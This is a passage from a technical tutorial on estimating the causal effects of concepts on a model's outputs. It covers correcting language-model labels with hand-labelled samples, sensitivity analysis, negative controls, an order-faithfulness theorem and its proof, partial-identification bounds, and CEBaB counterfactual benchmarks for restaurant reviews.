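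If the analyst knows the error rate, algebra can correct for random label errors. Let g be the number of good-service reviews whose food is actually good. With 10% of the labels flipped, the number recorded as good is 0.9g + 0.1(500 − g) = 370, so g = 400. The same method applied to the summed outputs gives totals of 320 for good food and 30 for bad. Dividing these by the 400 and 100 reviews gives the correct means of 0.8 and 0.3. *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (2012) gives general versions of this correction, including one for propensity weights. The algebra gives wrong answers if the error rate varies between groups and the analyst assumes that it doesn't.

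### Labels from a language model

Many analysts now get their labels from a language model, whose mistakes are rarely random. It may mislabel sarcasm, or label an enthusiastic review as praising the food when the review never mentions food. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression with labels that were 90% accurate and found that its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that a language model's labels are not enough on their own for valid estimates.

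The errors are especially misleading when the labelling model resembles the model being explained. In another made-up set of 1,000 reviews, half praise the service and half complain about it. The explained model outputs 0.8 for praise and 0.2 for complaints, except for 100 sarcastic complaints, which it also gives 0.8. Nothing else affects its output. The mean output is 0.8 for praise and (100 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.2) ÷ 500 = 0.32 for complaints, a difference of 0.48.

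| Who labels the reviews | Accuracy | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Careful people | 100% | 0.48 |
| A model that mistakes the 100 sarcastic complaints for praise | 90% | 0.60 |
| A model that mistakes 100 other complaints for praise | 90% | 0.35 |

Unrelated errors make the explained model look less responsive to service than it is. With shared errors, every review labelled as praise scores 0.8 and every review labelled as a complaint scores 0.2, which makes the model look more responsive than it is and hides its trouble with sarcasm. The accuracy of the labels doesn't show which kind of error they contain.

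Shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related versions of Llama did so 97% of the time, and two models with no publicly known connection, from Google and Writer, did so more than 99% of the time. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so switching to a better labelling model could make this problem worse even as it reduces total errors.

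Voting among several models is not a reliable solution either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Answering legal questions is different from labelling reviews, but the example shows that agreement between models can be weak evidence that a label is right.

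### Correcting the labels with a small hand-labelled sample

A better approach is to have people label a random sample of the inputs and use it to correct the rest. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does this for an average. In the form given by *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), the estimate is

mean model label over the large set + mean of (human label − model label) over the sample.

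Suppose a language model labels 10,000 reviews and finds good service in 60% of them. People then label 500 other reviews, drawn at random from the same source, and find good service in 50%. The model finds it in 59% of those same 500 reviews. The corrected estimate is 60 + (50 − 59) = 51%. A later version of this method, PPI++, multiplies the model's labels by a number λ in both terms. The estimate uses only the human labels when λ is 0 and matches the original formula when λ is 1. The analyst can choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

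Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), corrects each row instead. It replaces the label with

g + (R/π)(Y − g),

where g is a predicted label based on the language model's output, Y is the human label, R is 1 if a person labelled the input and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of choosing that input for hand-labelling. This is a doubly robust formula in which the analyst knows the probabilities exactly, having drawn the sample. The corrected labels are therefore right on average however bad the predictions are.

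A single corrected label can look absurd. If g = 0.9, π = 0.1 and a person says the service was bad (Y = 0), the corrected label is 0.9 − 9 = −8.1. This value makes sense only in a sum, where it also accounts for similar errors among the nine in ten reviews that nobody checked.

The probability π can differ between inputs, so people could check more of the reviews on which two labelling models disagree. But π must be above zero for every input. This matters here because when both models make the same error, they agree on the label.

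#### Correcting labels used as predictors

Egami and colleagues designed DSL for labels that serve as the outcome of a regression. When an analyst explains a model, the outcome is the output of f, which needs no correction, and the uncertain labels are the predictors. The analyst can't use corrected labels as predictors in an ordinary regression, because values such as −8.1 would distort the coefficients.

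Stratification avoids this problem. Membership in a group, such as the reviews with good food and good service, is itself a label of 0 or 1. The group's mean output is the sum of f times this label, divided by the sum of the label. With corrected labels, both sums are correct on average.

In the table with 10% of the food labels flipped, the group recorded as having good food and good service contains 370 reviews with a total output of 291. Suppose people relabel 200 of the 1,000 reviews, so each one stands for five. If the sample is perfectly representative, they find eight reviews missing from the group, with outputs of 0.8 each, and two that don't belong in it, with outputs of 0.3 each. The corrected count is 370 + 5 × 8 − 5 × 2 = 400. The corrected total is 291 + 5 × 8 × 0.8 − 5 × 2 × 0.3 = 320, which gives the right mean of 0.8. Repeating this for the other groups brings the estimate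 for service back to 0.10. The error rate doesn't have to be the same everywhere, so the method also works for sarcasm. A real sample would not match the full set exactly, so the estimate would vary around 0.10.

*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends PPI to regressions where a model has supplied any subset of the variables, including the predictors, and uses the bootstrap to compute confidence intervals. The R package pspa can correct both predictors and outcomes, whereas ipd corrects only outcomes, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026).

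#### How much the model's labels add

The simplest alternative, which is also unbiased, is to discard the language model's labels and use only the 200 hand-labelled reviews. If outputs within each group had a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier table on rare combinations, the 95% interval for service would run from about 0.03 to 0.17, compared with 0.07 to 0.13 if people labelled all 1,000.

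The corrections can do better than this, but often not by much. In one test, Egami and colleagues estimated the share of misinformation in 500 texts using 100 hand labels. The language model's labels were 77.6% accurate.

| Method | Average bias (percentage points) | Share of 95% intervals containing the truth | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 9.0 | 0.6% | 9.2 |
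| Hand labels only | 0.0 | 94.8% | 5.0 |
| DSL | 0.0 | 96.2% | 4.3 |

The gain from DSL depends on how good the model's labels are. On a toxicity task, where they were only 56.6% accurate, DSL had a typical error of 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for hand labels alone.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often analyses report an effect that does not exist. The rate should be 5% at the usual significance level, but it was 30–38% with uncorrected model labels, even when researchers mixed in some human ones. A correction called CDI brought the rate back to 5% with as few as 100 human labels. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the best balance between reporting false effects and missing real ones or getting their direction wrong.

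Corrections can also fail. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), DSL did worse than both PPI and hand labels alone on one misinformation dataset, at every sample size. The researchers couldn't find the cause but suspect the instability that often affects weighting methods.

The labelling model's probabilities are worth keeping as well as its final labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that this choice can affect the precision of the corrected estimate. A label of "good" for service could come from a probability of 0.55 or 0.99, and the correction can use that difference only if the probabilities are kept.

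All these methods treat the hand labels as correct, so they can't fix a mistake that the annotators also make. The annotators can also use the sample to label a concept that the original dataset left out, such as food, and check whether it changes the estimate for service.

### How strong would a missing confounder have to be?

Some concepts will remain unlabelled. A sensitivity analysis estimates how strongly a missing confounder would have to be related to the concept and the output to change the conclusion.

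Cinelli and Hazlett measure both relationships with a partial R², the share of the remaining variation that a variable explains after accounting for the variables already in the regression. Let A be the confounder's partial R² with the output and B its partial R² with the concept. The size of the bias is

√(A × B / (1 − B)) × (standard deviation of the output ÷ standard deviation of the concept),

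where both standard deviations describe what the regression leaves unexplained: the output after removing the concept and other labels, and the concept after removing the other labels.

Suppose again that the food labels are missing from the 1,000 reviews. Food explains 36% of the variation in service, so B = 0.36. Food and service together determine the output completely, so A = 1. The standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.5, so their ratio is 0.4. The formula gives √(0.36 / 0.64) × 0.4 = 0.30, the same bias as before.

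An analyst without food labels doesn't know A or B. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore suggest reporting a "robustness value", the strength that a confounder would need on both measures to reduce the estimate to zero:

RV = ½(√(k⁴ + 4k²) − k²), with k² = R² / (1 − R²).

Here R² is the share of the output's variation that the concept explains. For service it is 0.5, so k = 1 and the robustness value is 0.62. A confounder would have to explain 62% of the variation in service and 62% of the remaining variation in the output to remove the effect entirely.

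The true effect is not zero, but the estimate of 0.4 is still four times too large. The robustness value doesn't reveal this error because it concerns only whether confounding could explain the whole estimate. An analyst who wants to know the size of an effect should also consider whether confounding could explain part of the estimate.

Cinelli and Hazlett also consider an extreme scenario in which the confounder explains all the remaining variation in the output (A = 1). In studies of people, this is usually pessimistic, since much of the variation is chance. A model that always returns the same output for the same text has no such chance variation, so whatever the labels fail to explain must come from something else in the text. Setting A to 1 is therefore a sensible starting point, and the analysis then depends on how closely the unlabelled content goes with the concept:

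| Share of variation in service explained (B) | Possible bias | Effect if the bias is upwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The analyst has to decide from outside knowledge which rows are plausible. Someone who thought that no unlabelled concept could explain more than 10% of the variation in service would wrongly conclude that the effect was at least 0.27. Cinelli and Hazlett show how to set limits by comparison with a labelled concept, for instance by assuming that the missing confounder is no more strongly related to service than ambiance is. They warn that informal comparisons of this kind can mislead.

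Another common measure, the E-value, uses ratios. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), where RR is the ratio of the two groups' risks. The output in the table is a probability, so RR = 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33 and E = 4.1. To explain away the whole difference, a confounder would have to be linked to both service and the output by ratios of at least 4.1. Food is 4 times as likely to be good when the service is good, and it raises the output by a factor of at most 3.5, so food falls just short of this threshold. This is consistent with the small effect of service that remains after adjusting for food.

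### Testing for confounding with a concept that has no effect

A negative control is a concept that the analyst knows has no effect on the output. If the method reports an effect for it, something is wrong. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020) calls this a negative control exposure and describes an association between it and the outcome as compelling evidence of remaining confounding.

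A concept created by tossing a coin for each review can't be used to detect confounding. Its estimated effect will be close to zero under any amount of confounding, because the coin has no connection with the food or anything else in the text. In the table without food labels, the estimate for the coin is close to zero even though the estimate for service is four times too large. A random label can reveal little more than a programming error or an interval that is too narrow.

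*Negative controls and how to use them* explains that a control has to share the unmeasured confounding it is meant to detect. For the reviews, the control could be the result of a confidential hygiene inspection, which diners never see and f never receives. The result can't affect the output, but well-run restaurants tend to have both clean kitchens and good food.

Suppose 70% of the reviews with good food and 30% of those with bad food come from restaurants that passed, whatever the service was like. The estimated effect of passing depends on what the analyst adjusts for:

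| Adjusted for | Estimated effect of passing the inspection |
|---|---|
| Service only | 0.14 |
| Service and food, with 10% of the food labels wrong | 0.06 |
| Service and food, with correct labels | 0.00 |

The true effect is zero, so the first two results reveal a problem. The control detects wrong labels as well as missing ones, but it doesn't measure the bias for other concepts. Without food labels, the error is 0.14 for the inspection but 0.30 for service, so subtracting the inspection's error from the service estimate would still give the wrong answer.

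A suitable control is harder to find when the concept is in the text, because the analyst needs independent evidence that f ignores it. Goyal and colleagues had such evidence for the network that ignored the colour of the bars, so the network's conditional difference for colour showed that the comparison was confounded.

*Negative controls* points out that a control can also fail in both directions. Two biases may cancel and leave an estimate near zero despite serious confounding. An estimate far from zero may come from a different problem, such as selecting the reviews by their star rating, that does not affect the concept of interest in the same way.

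## What the observed data cannot settle

The table of 1,000 reviews was consistent with two causal graphs that implied different effects of service. The same ambiguity can reverse the ranking of two concepts, and more observed data will not remove it.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose each input has two features, a and b, each equal to 0 or 1, and the model f returns their average, (a + b)/2. Each input also has labels for two concepts, T₁ and T₂, which are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Feature a agrees with T₁ in 90% of the inputs, and feature b agrees with T₂ in 70%.

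When T₁ is 1, a averages 0.9 and b averages 0.5, so the mean output is 0.7. When T₁ is 0, the mean output is 0.3. The conditional difference for T₁ is therefore 0.4. The same calculation for T₂ gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

In world A, the concepts cause the features. Setting T₁ to 1 in every input would make a equal 1 in 90% of them, and setting it to 0 would make a equal 1 in 10%. The causal concept effects are 0.4 for T₁ and 0.2 for T₂, the same as the conditional differences.

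In world B, a hidden coin toss U causes both T₁ and a. T₁ always equals U, and a agrees with U 90% of the time, but T₁ causes nothing. Setting T₁ to a new value would leave U and a unchanged, so its effect is zero. T₂ still causes b and still has an effect of 0.2, which is now larger than the effect of T₁.

Both worlds produce the same mix of inputs. Out of 1,000, the expected numbers are:

| | a = 1 | a = 0 |
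|---|---|---|
| T₁ = 1 | 450 | 50 |
| T₁ = 0 | 50 | 450 |

T₂ and b also have the same distribution in both worlds. Any calculation that uses only the inputs, outputs and labels therefore gives the same ranking in both, and that ranking is wrong in at least one of them.

Adjusting for feature a doesn't solve the problem. Among inputs with the same value of a, T₁ makes no difference to the output, so the adjusted estimate is zero in both worlds:

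| Method | Estimate for T₁ | World A (true effect 0.4) | World B (true effect 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional difference | 0.4 | Correct | Wrong |
| Adjusting for a | 0 | Wrong | Correct |

Adjusting for *a* removes the effect in world A, where *a* is a mediator, but is correct in world B, where *a* carries the confounding.

Knowing f completely doesn't help either, because f has the same formula in both worlds. Someone with the model's weights could confirm that the model uses a, but still wouldn't know whether changing T₁ would change a.

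Worlds between these two are also possible, where a follows T₁ in some inputs and U in the rest. The data stay the same, and the effect of T₁ is 0.4 times the share of inputs in which a follows T₁. The ranking reverses once a follows U in more than half of the inputs.

### Order-faithfulness

Gat and colleagues prove a general result about such reversals. It uses a property they call order-faithfulness, which requires an explanation method to rank concept changes in the same order as their true effects. If S is the method's score for a change, the method is order-faithful when

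E[S(C₁)] > E[S(C₂)] if and only if CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂).

C₁ and C₂ are two changes to the same concept or to different ones, such as service from bad to good and food from bad to good. The expectation averages over datasets drawn from the same process, so a wrong ranking caused by a small sample doesn't count against the method.

Order-faithfulness allows scores on any scale, so a method that doubled every effect would be order-faithful even though its estimates would be badly wrong. Gat and colleagues therefore treat the property as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Their example is a hiring model, where an auditor needs to know whether gender has more influence than experience. Toker and colleagues later turned the property into a benchmark score.

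The conditional difference failed this requirement in the earlier example where it ranked service above generous portions, although portions had three times the effect.

The definition compares signed effects, so a change that lowers the output by 0.5 ranks below one that raises it by 0.1. An analyst ranking concepts by importance would normally compare the absolute sizes of the effects instead. A method could get one of these rankings right and the other wrong.

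### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has two halves:

- A method based on approximate counterfactuals is order-faithful for every data-generating process and every pair of concept changes.
- For every data-generating process, there is a slightly modified process, a model and a pair of changes for which a given non-causal method is not order-faithful.

The first half has a short proof. On an approximate counterfactual, f returns the output for the true counterfactual plus an error ε that averages zero. The method averages the outputs on the approximate counterfactuals for each of the two concept values and subtracts. Since the errors average zero,

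E[f(approximate counterfactual)] = E[f(true counterfactual) + ε] = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)].

The expected difference between the two averages therefore equals the CaCE, and scores whose expected values equal the true effects must rank those effects correctly.

The proof of the second half builds a process in which a hidden confounder reverses two effects without changing the observed data:

1. Start with any process that has at least two concepts. If the method already ranks two changes wrongly, the proof is complete, so assume that it ranks them all correctly.
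2. Choose a concept C₁ that no other concept causes, and a second concept C₂. Suppose that changing C₁ from c₁ to c₁′ has the larger effect, and let d be the difference between the two effects. If C₂ has the larger effect, the same argument works with the signs reversed.
3. Add a hidden concept C₀ that determines C₁. When C₀ is 0, C₁ is always c₁. When C₀ is 1, C₁ is always c₁′. When C₀ is 2, C₁ takes one of its other values, if it has any. Choose the probabilities so that every value of C₁ is as common as before.
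4. Replace f with a new model, f′(x) = f(x) + 2d × [C₁ = c₁] − 2d × [C₀ = 0], where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not.
5. In the observed data, C₁ equals c₁ exactly when C₀ equals 0. The two extra terms always cancel, so f′ gives the same outputs as f. The method receives the same data and returns the same ranking.
6. An intervention on C₁ leaves C₀ alone, so the terms no longer cancel. Changing C₁ from c₁ to c₁′ removes the first term and keeps the second, which lowers the effect by 2d. The effect of C₁ is now smaller than that of C₂ by d, and the method's ranking is wrong.

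C₁ must have no causes among the other concepts because otherwise changing C₂ might also change C₁. The extra terms would then alter the effect of C₂ as well.

In world A, the effects are 0.4 and 0.2, so d is 0.2 and each extra term has a size of 0.4. Setting T₁ to 0 gives a mean output of 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.5, because C₀ is 0 in half of the inputs. Setting T₁ to 1 gives 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the new effect is zero, as in world B.

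The printed proof mistakenly swaps the signs of the two extra terms. With the printed signs, the mean outputs would be 0.1 and 0.9, so the effect of T₁ would rise to 0.8 and T₁ would still rank first. Swapping the signs back, as in step 4, fixes the proof.

A more serious difficulty is that f′ requires the value of C₀. A real text classifier receives only the text, so it can't give the same text different outputs depending on a hidden variable. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that they give f′ "oracle access" to the concepts. They suggest that in practice C₀ might alter the text before the model reads it, but then the inputs in the dataset would not be the ones the model received.

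The two-worlds example avoids this difficulty. Its model is an ordinary function of the input and is the same in both worlds, which differ only in where feature a comes from.

### A general limit on observational data

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) sort questions into three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. The conditional difference belongs to the first layer, the CaCE to the second and the effect on an individual input to the third. The paper proves that for any causal model there is another that matches it on everything in the first layer but differs on something in the second.

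One example is a drug that doctors prescribe mainly to patients with high blood pressure. In this population, only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. About 74% of the patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug looks very beneficial in the records because doctors give it mainly to the patients it helps.

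Confounding can also hide a real effect. In another of their examples, treatment and recovery are unrelated in the data. These data fit a process in which treatment has no effect. They also fit one in which treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, but the people who would benefit never get the treatment.

Bareinboim and colleagues usually build the second causal model in their proof by letting a single hidden variable determine all the others. An analyst who is explaining f can't use this construction unchanged, because f's output depends causally on its input. But a hidden variable could determine each input together with its labels, while f still computes the output from the input. Changing a label would then leave the input the same, so every concept would have no effect on the output. This process fits any table of inputs, outputs and labels.

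It also gives a simpler proof of the second half of Gat and colleagues' theorem. If all the true effects are zero, they are tied, and any method that gives two changes different expected scores ranks them wrongly. This proof needs no oracle, but it assumes that a label can change without the input changing.

Experiments are limited too, because they can measure average effects but usually can't show what would have happened in a single case. In the clinic example, an experiment on many patients could measure how often coughs cause sore throats without showing whether a particular patient's cough caused their sore throat.

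Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible despite their result. An analyst who knows enough of the causal graph can sometimes estimate an effect from observational data alone. Some methods can recover parts of the graph from data, but they need their own assumptions about how the data arose.

### What the theorem shows about a particular dataset

The theorem shows that for each process, there is another on which a non-causal method would fail, but not that the method fails on a given dataset. If the data come from world A, for example, the conditional difference is exactly right. The theorem also doesn't give the probability that the data come from world A rather than world B.

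The modification adds only one variable and two arrows to the causal graph, but the new variable completely determines C₁, which is the strongest confounding possible. A weaker confounder might not change the ranking. In the worlds between A and B, for example, T₁ still ranks higher as long as a follows U in fewer than half of the inputs.

Gat and colleagues write in their abstract that approximating counterfactuals "is required" for faithful explanations. This claim is stronger than what they prove, since the conditional difference gives a faithful explanation in world A without any counterfactuals. The analyst instead needs a good reason to believe the data come from a process like world A.

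### How much the first half assumes

The first half of the theorem follows almost directly from its definition, which assumes that errors in the approximate counterfactuals average zero. The proof shows that the average of these counterfactuals is then correct, but it does not show whether a real method meets this condition.

Suppose a language model rewrites reviews to change bad service into good service, but also tends to make the whole review more cheerful. The true effect of service is 0.1, and the extra cheerfulness adds 0.15 to the estimate. If the true effect of generous portions is 0.2 and the edits to portions cause no bias, the estimates are 0.25 for service and 0.20 for portions, so service wrongly appears to have the larger effect. Averaging over ten rewrites of each review would reduce the random error but leave this bias in place.

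*LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* compared several language models on three tasks and found that their counterfactuals were fluent but changed more than necessary. The goal was to flip a model's prediction with as few changes as possible, which is different from changing one named concept. Extra changes also cause bias only if they tend to push the output in one direction. Still, the finding gives some reason not to assume that the average error is zero.

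*TimeSAE* (2026), which presents a method for explaining models of time series, limits the size of the errors instead of requiring them to average zero. It describes the order as safe when the combined errors are smaller than the causal effects. For a ranking, the gap between the two effects matters more than their size. If the effects are 0.30 and 0.25, errors of −0.04 and +0.04 give estimates of 0.26 and 0.29. Both errors are much smaller than the effects, but the estimates reverse their order. If each error is smaller than half the gap, the order is always right.

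Toker and colleagues can produce exact counterfactuals because they specify the entire process that generates their texts, including the language model that writes them. Nobody can specify that process for real reviews. In their tests, a form of matching performed better overall than generating counterfactuals, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't show which method works best in practice.

### Assumptions matter more than the type of calculation

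Adjustment and matching are also calculations on observed data, so the second half of the theorem applies to them too, even when they use the labels of the other concepts. In the two-worlds example, adjusting for T₂ leaves the estimate for T₁ at 0.4 in both worlds.

Matching on labels can fit both of the theorem's definitions. This seems to create a contradiction, because the theorem would then imply that matching is always order-faithful and also that there is some process for which it is not.

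The contradiction disappears because the matches qualify as approximate counterfactuals only in world A, where their errors average zero. Take an input with T₁ = 1 and match it to one with T₁ = 0 and the same T₂. The first has an average output of 0.7 and the second 0.3. In world A, changing T₁ to 0 would lower the first input's average to 0.3, the same as its match's. In world B, the change would leave the average at 0.7, so the errors average −0.4.

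The theorem thus compares the methods under unequal conditions. Its first half covers only cases in which the counterfactual method's main assumption holds, while its second half includes processes that violate the non-causal method's assumptions. If those assumptions are also required to hold, the conditional difference has a guarantee too, because it is order-faithful for every process in which the concepts are unconfounded.

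Generating counterfactuals also requires assumptions. Someone who edits an input to change T₁ has to decide whether a should change as well. An editor who believes in world A will often change it and get an average effect of 0.4, while one who believes in world B will leave it alone and get zero. Running f on the edited inputs gives the correct output for each edit but doesn't show which editor made the right changes.

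It is therefore more useful to distinguish methods by whether their causal assumptions hold. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, make the same point about the whole field: causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those that suffice to describe associations.

### The reply about causal graphs

Gat and colleagues accept that their methods need a causal graph, usually from an expert in the subject. They argue that accurate causal estimation requires one anyway, and that their theorem shows what can go wrong without it. They think the effort is worthwhile in fields such as healthcare, where a doctor shouldn't rely on correlations to interpret a model's recommendation. They also expect building graphs to become more automatic.

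Drawing a causal graph is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the graph is right. For example, if the unobserved circumstances behind the four CEBaB concepts also affected what diners wrote about prices, adjusting for the other three labels would not be enough to remove the confounding. The observed data might look the same whether or not those circumstances had this effect.

Gat and colleagues also study only graphs where the effect is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the observed data together determine it. The confounder in their proof has no label, so an analyst could not adjust for it even after drawing it in the graph. Matching on the available labels would fail in that case, as the conditional difference does.

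Software could suggest likely confounders from general knowledge or earlier studies. But if it used only the table, it could not distinguish world A from world B, and neither could a human analyst, because both worlds produce the same table.

### Labels that come from the text

World B may seem strange when people read the labels off the input, because the concept then can't be completely disconnected from what f receives. This rules out the extreme process in which labels can change while every input stays the same.

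The observed data doesn't rule out world B in general. Suppose T₁ is whether a review praises the food and a is whether it contains an exclamation mark. In world A, praising the food leads diners to use exclamation marks. In world B, cheerful diners tend to do both, but the praise doesn't cause the punctuation. In world B, changing "superb risotto!" to "bland risotto!" would therefore change T₁ and leave a unchanged. If f depends only on punctuation, its output stays the same.

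World B makes no sense if people assigned the label using a alone. If a recorded whether the review called the food "superb", and annotators counted exactly those reviews as praise, nobody could change the label without changing a. The analyst therefore has to distinguish the parts of the text that express the concept from those that only tend to accompany it.

Goyal and colleagues' coloured bars are a real example of world B. Anyone can read the colour label from the image, and changing the colour changes the pixels, yet recolouring the bars did not change the output of the network that ignored colour.

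Labels from metadata, such as the gender in an author's profile, fit world B even more easily, because correcting them does not change the text.

### Bounds from partial knowledge

An analyst who doesn't know the whole causal graph can still narrow the range of possible effects. In the two-worlds example, the output of f always lies between 0 and 1, which is enough to calculate a first set of bounds.

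Consider the mean output if every input had T₁ = 1. Half of the inputs already do, and their mean is 0.7. Setting T₁ to the value it already has changes nothing, so this half would still average 0.7. The other half could average anything from 0 to 1. The overall mean must therefore lie between

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35 and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85.

By the same reasoning, the mean would be between 0.15 and 0.65 if every input had T₁ = 0. The smallest possible effect of T₁ is therefore 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30, and the largest is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. The effect of T₂ is between −0.40 and 0.60.

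For a concept with two values and an output between 0 and 1, these bounds are exactly 1 apart, half the width of the full range from −1 to 1. They always include zero, so they can never establish that a concept has an effect. More data makes the estimates of the bounds more precise but doesn't bring the bounds closer together.

Additional assumptions can narrow them:

| Assumption | Effect of T₁ | Effect of T₂ |
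|---|---|---|
| The output is between 0 and 1 | −0.30 to 0.70 | −0.40 to 0.60 |
| Also, T₁ can change only a, and T₂ can change only b | −0.05 to 0.45 | −0.15 to 0.35 |
| The output is between 0 and 1, and the concept never lowers it | 0 to 0.70 | 0 to 0.60 |
| The concept never lowers the output, and any confounding is upwards | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.20 |
| There is no confounding | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The second row uses the formula for f. Changing only a can change the output by at most 0.5, so the range of possible values for each unknown output is half as wide.

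In the fourth row, upward confounding means that inputs with the concept would have at least as high an average output as the others if every input had the concept, and also if none did. The mean with T₁ = 1 everywhere is then at most 0.7 and the mean with T₁ = 0 everywhere is at least 0.3, so the effect can't exceed the conditional difference of 0.4. World B is at the bottom of this range and world A is at the top.

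Only the last row determines how the two concepts rank. But an analyst can make a different assumption about each concept. For example, if a tester had assigned T₂ by coin toss, its effect would be exactly 0.20, and T₁ would rank higher only if its effect were above 0.20.

If food, the confounder, is unlabeled in the 1,000 restaurant reviews, the mean outputs are 0.7 for good service and 0.3 for bad service, the same as for T₁. The bounds on the effect of service are therefore also −0.30 to 0.70, and the true effect of 0.1 lies between them.

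If the analyst can justify assuming that good service never lowers the output and that well-run restaurants push the estimate upwards, the range for the effect becomes 0 to 0.40, with the conditional difference as the upper limit. Both assumptions are true for these reviews. A limit of 0.40 is not very informative, but a conditional difference of 0.02 would have let the analyst conclude that service has almost no effect on the output.

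## Testing the estimates against counterfactuals

An analyst can run a real model even without a formula like those in the made-up examples. If someone rewrites a review so that the service is good instead of bad, the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions is the effect of that change. The analyst can then check whether an estimate from observed data matches that difference.

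The test has four steps:

1. Collect counterfactual pairs, each with an original input and a version in which one concept differs.
2. Run f on both versions and subtract the outputs to get the actual change.
3. Use the explanation method to predict this change without giving it the second version.
4. Measure the distance between the actual and predicted changes, and average it over all the pairs.

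Abraham and colleagues call the result the ICaCE error:

ICaCE error = (1/N) Σ Dist(f(x′) − f(x), estimate for x),

where x′ is the counterfactual version of x, N is the number of pairs and Dist is a measure of distance. Lower is better.

### Three measures of distance

A classifier returns a probability for each class, so a change in its output is a list of numbers. Suppose a model gives a review probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for negative, neutral and positive. After someone edits the review to say the service was good, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The actual change is therefore (−0.4, 0, +0.4). Suppose a method predicted (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2).

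The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two changes:

√(0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.37.

The cosine distance compares only their directions. It is 1 minus the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the lengths of the two changes. The lengths are √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.566 and √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.245, so the distance is

1 − (0.04 + 0 + 0.08) ÷ (0.566 × 0.245) = 0.13.

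The norm difference compares only the lengths: 0.566 − 0.245 = 0.32.

Other predictions for the same review show what each measure misses:

| Predicted change | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2) | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| (−0.2, 0, +0.2), half the actual change | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| (+0.4, 0, −0.4), the exact opposite | 1.13 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0), no change | 0.57 | undefined | 0.57 |

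The norm difference gives a perfect score to a prediction that has everything backwards, so it is useful only alongside the others.

### Human-written counterfactuals for restaurant reviews

CEBaB provides pairs of original and edited restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers edited the 2,299 original reviews with specific goals, such as making the opinion of the food negative or removing any opinion about the noise, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers gave each text a star rating, and a label or rating counted only if at least three of the five agreed.

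The pairs already answer the question that explanation methods try to answer. The table gives the average effect of changing each concept from negative to positive, both on people's ratings and on the most probable rating from BERT, a small language model trained to predict them:

| Concept | Change in people's ratings (stars) | Change in BERT's rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
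| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT seems to give service and ambiance more weight than people do.

The rewritten texts are only approximate counterfactuals. In one pair, the ambiance label changes from negative to unknown, as intended, but "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" also becomes "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", so the rating jumps from 1 star to 5. Two workers can also rewrite the same review differently. In 176 CEBaB cases, two workers had the same review and the same goal, and most of the resulting ratings were within one star of each other. Even a perfect explanation method would therefore have some error on this test.

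A model trained on both versions of a review could learn the effects of the edits directly, which an ordinary model can't do. Abraham and colleagues therefore created an exclusive training set of 1,755 texts, with only one from each group of an original and its edits. The full training set has 11,728 texts. They also kept each group together when dividing the data into training and test sets, so no test review has a near-copy in the training set.

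#### The scores

Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM (an older type of network) on the exclusive set. The table gives the L2, cosine and norm difference errors, in that order, for predicting one of five star ratings. The random guess is the difference between two random sets of probabilities.

| Explained model | Random guess | Conditional difference | S-learner | Approx |
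|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.94 / 1.00 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.72 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.63 / 0.54 | 0.81 / 0.61 / 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 0.97 / 1.00 / 0.72 | 0.86 / 0.74 / 0.67 | 0.78 / 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.60 / 0.45 |
| GPT-2 | 0.81 / 1.00 / 0.52 | 0.68 / 0.67 / 0.47 | 0.60 / 0.59 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.59 / 0.41 |
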